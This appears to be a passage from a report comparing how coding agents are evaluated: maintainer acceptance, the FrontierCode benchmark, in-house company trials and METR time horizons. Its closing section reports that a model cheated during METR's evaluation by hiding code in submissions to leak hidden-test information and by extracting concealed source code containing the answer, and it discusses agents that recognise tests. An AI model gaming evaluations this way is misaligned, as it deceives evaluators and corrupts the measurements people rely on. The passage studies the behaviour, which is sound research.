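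The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference may reflect the reviewer as much as the project. METR also found that acceptance had risen more slowly than resolve rates, but this result mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were state of the art when released.

Acceptance rates in live projects are also lower than the leading resolve rates. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, compared with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose because live pull requests cover all kinds of work, people may have revised them, and a project can turn down good code it does not want. The team works at Tessl, a software vendor with an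 interest in new ways to evaluate agents.

### Benchmarks that grade for merging

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement of patches into a repeatable grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of this benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover behaviour, tests, style and whether the patch changes more than it should.

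Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed them. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted score across all the criteria. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer many requirements from the code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The table shows each model at its best effort setting.

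| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

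The top score of 45.5% reflects both the share of tasks on which the agent clears the blocking criteria and the share of points it earns on those tasks, so it is not the percentage of patches fit to merge. An agent could get this score by clearing the criteria on 50% of tasks and earning 91% of the points on those, or by clearing them on 70% and earning 65%. The share of tasks on which it clears the criteria must be at least as high as the score, because no patch can earn more than full marks.

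GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 each resolve about 97% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, but Astra scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0. Models with similar resolve rates near 100% can therefore differ greatly on harder work. The two benchmarks use different tasks as well as different grading, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from code quality.

FrontierCode deliberately grades some requirements that the task text does not state. For example, if the text reports a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent should fix both. An auditor of SWE-bench might call such a test unfair. Cognition argues that a careful reader of the code could work out the requirement. That is reasonable for a duplicated bug but less so for matters of taste. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so maintainers may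 apply different criteria.

The standard may also be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found edge cases that the merged changes had missed.

Cognition also ranks its own model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. SWE-2 falls from third of these eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, so the new version does not obviously favour it. Cognition's accuracy claim is harder to assess, because Lu and colleagues state it in two ways. They say FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere on the same page they apply the 81% to all grading errors.

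### Work inside companies

The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro were far lower on startups' private code than on public projects. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided a different kind of evidence, from tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), these are the estimated shares that agents completed without human intervention:

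| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the problem, because a task may still have ended well and saved time even if a person stepped in.

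Company work differs from a public benchmark in several ways besides secrecy. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A company's code may depend on in-house libraries that no model saw in training, and an employee may leave out background that colleagues would know. Nobody has selected the tasks for clear issues and reliable tests. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, which could raise the success rate if they keep the hardest work for themselves.

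Another in-house trial gave a less favourable result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is a research group, so this is evidence about professional work in general more than about bug fixing.

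### Parts of the job that the format leaves out

A benchmark task normally starts with a bug report, so the agent doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. When SWE-sweep withheld the reports, the best model resolved less than 5% of the recorded bugs.

The agent also can't ask what an unclear report means. As OpenAI notes, issues and pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and the benchmark gives the agent only part of the exchange. Senior SWE-Bench and FrontierCode use short texts to test how well an agent infers what the user wants, which is a different skill from recognising when to ask. A good programmer would often ask before choosing between two equally reasonable designs, although Cognition's stated ideal is an agent that works without repeated clarifications.

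In most bug-fixing tasks, the original developer has already made the main design decisions, and the tests depend on them. Gorinova and colleagues point out that developers also ask agents to define new interfaces or choose between overall designs. They argue that hidden tests check only local behaviour, so an agent could pass every test with code that duplicates existing functions or ignores the project's structure. The patches that METR's maintainers rejected for quality alone are the most direct evidence that this happens.

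The effects of a patch on later maintenance are the least studied. Gorinova and colleagues list reverted changes, reports of failures in live systems and customer feedback as the signals closest to the truth, but these take days or weeks to arrive and are hard to trace to a single change. METR's maintainer reviews and FrontierCode's criteria are both applied before anyone has used the patch, so their results are experienced people's predictions about how the code will hold up.

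### Why a resolve rate may understate an agent

The agents in METR's maintainer study submitted their patches once and received no comments, while many of the human patches had been through review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the quality problems. Missing documentation and bad formatting are easy to correct once someone points them out. A study that allowed one round of comments might find a much smaller gap.

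Strict tests can also lower the score by rejecting correct patches, as Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests suggested. METR found less of this problem when its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found wrongly rejected patches for only one issue. However, METR did not choose these patches at random.

Resolve rates also broadly agree with other measures of coding ability. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on four benchmarks, including the hidden-test benchmark DeepSWE. GPT-6 Astra is first on three, and Cognition's older SWE-1.7 is last on all four. The agreement is weaker for the models in between. Kimi K3 is a point ahead of Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but scores 21.5% to Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer command-line benchmark.

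Some recent results involve much larger tasks than fixing small bugs. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its builders deleted the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers and asked agents to write something better within five hours, without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code on 28 of the 48.

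Better models also appear to help people work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

### Longer tasks

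METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agents are improving quickly on longer work. METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the task's length t:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\ln T_{50}-\ln t)}}$$

The time horizon T<sub>50</sub> is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025,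 had a horizon of about an hour.

This growth has outpaced some expert forecasts. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March already thought that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The trend is better established than the exact horizons. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with various assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

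Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks is therefore a much larger advance than going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks, which makes the recent gains more impressive.

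The same finding affects METR's maintainer study, which also expresses its results as time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded with hidden tests and eight minutes when maintainers graded it. If difficulty on SWE-bench also barely changes with task length over most of that range, a moderate drop in the success rate is enough to produce this large difference.

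The long time horizons METR reports apply to tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models using rewards.

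*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the projections from a general index of AI capabilities rather than from METR's measurements of the same models.

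The gap is smaller but still large in a rougher comparison at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours, far below the working week reported for METR's tasks. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI's figure counts any task that needed human help as a failure. The internal rates are also rising quickly, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling between March and October.

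### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it would at work. It might check its patch more carefully, or spend its effort looking for the grader. Bug-fixing benchmarks are easy to recognise because many of the tasks are public and some models can recall a fix from the task's ID alone.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the evaluation or breaking the task's rules to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these runs.

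Sol probed for hidden tests, so it evidently treated at least that task as a test. This wouldn't have been hard to recognize, since a task that accepts intermediate submissions makes the grading fairly obvious. METR believes that the evaluation's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, which makes its behavior in ordinary work harder to predict.

An agent that expects to be graded could have a higher or lower resolve rate than it would on the same bugs at work. It may score lower if it wastes time attacking a secure grader, and it would score higher if expecting a grade makes it take more care. To measure the difference, evaluators could give an agent the same unpublished bugs twice, once in a typical benchmark format and once as ordinary requests in a working project, and have maintainers review both sets of patches.
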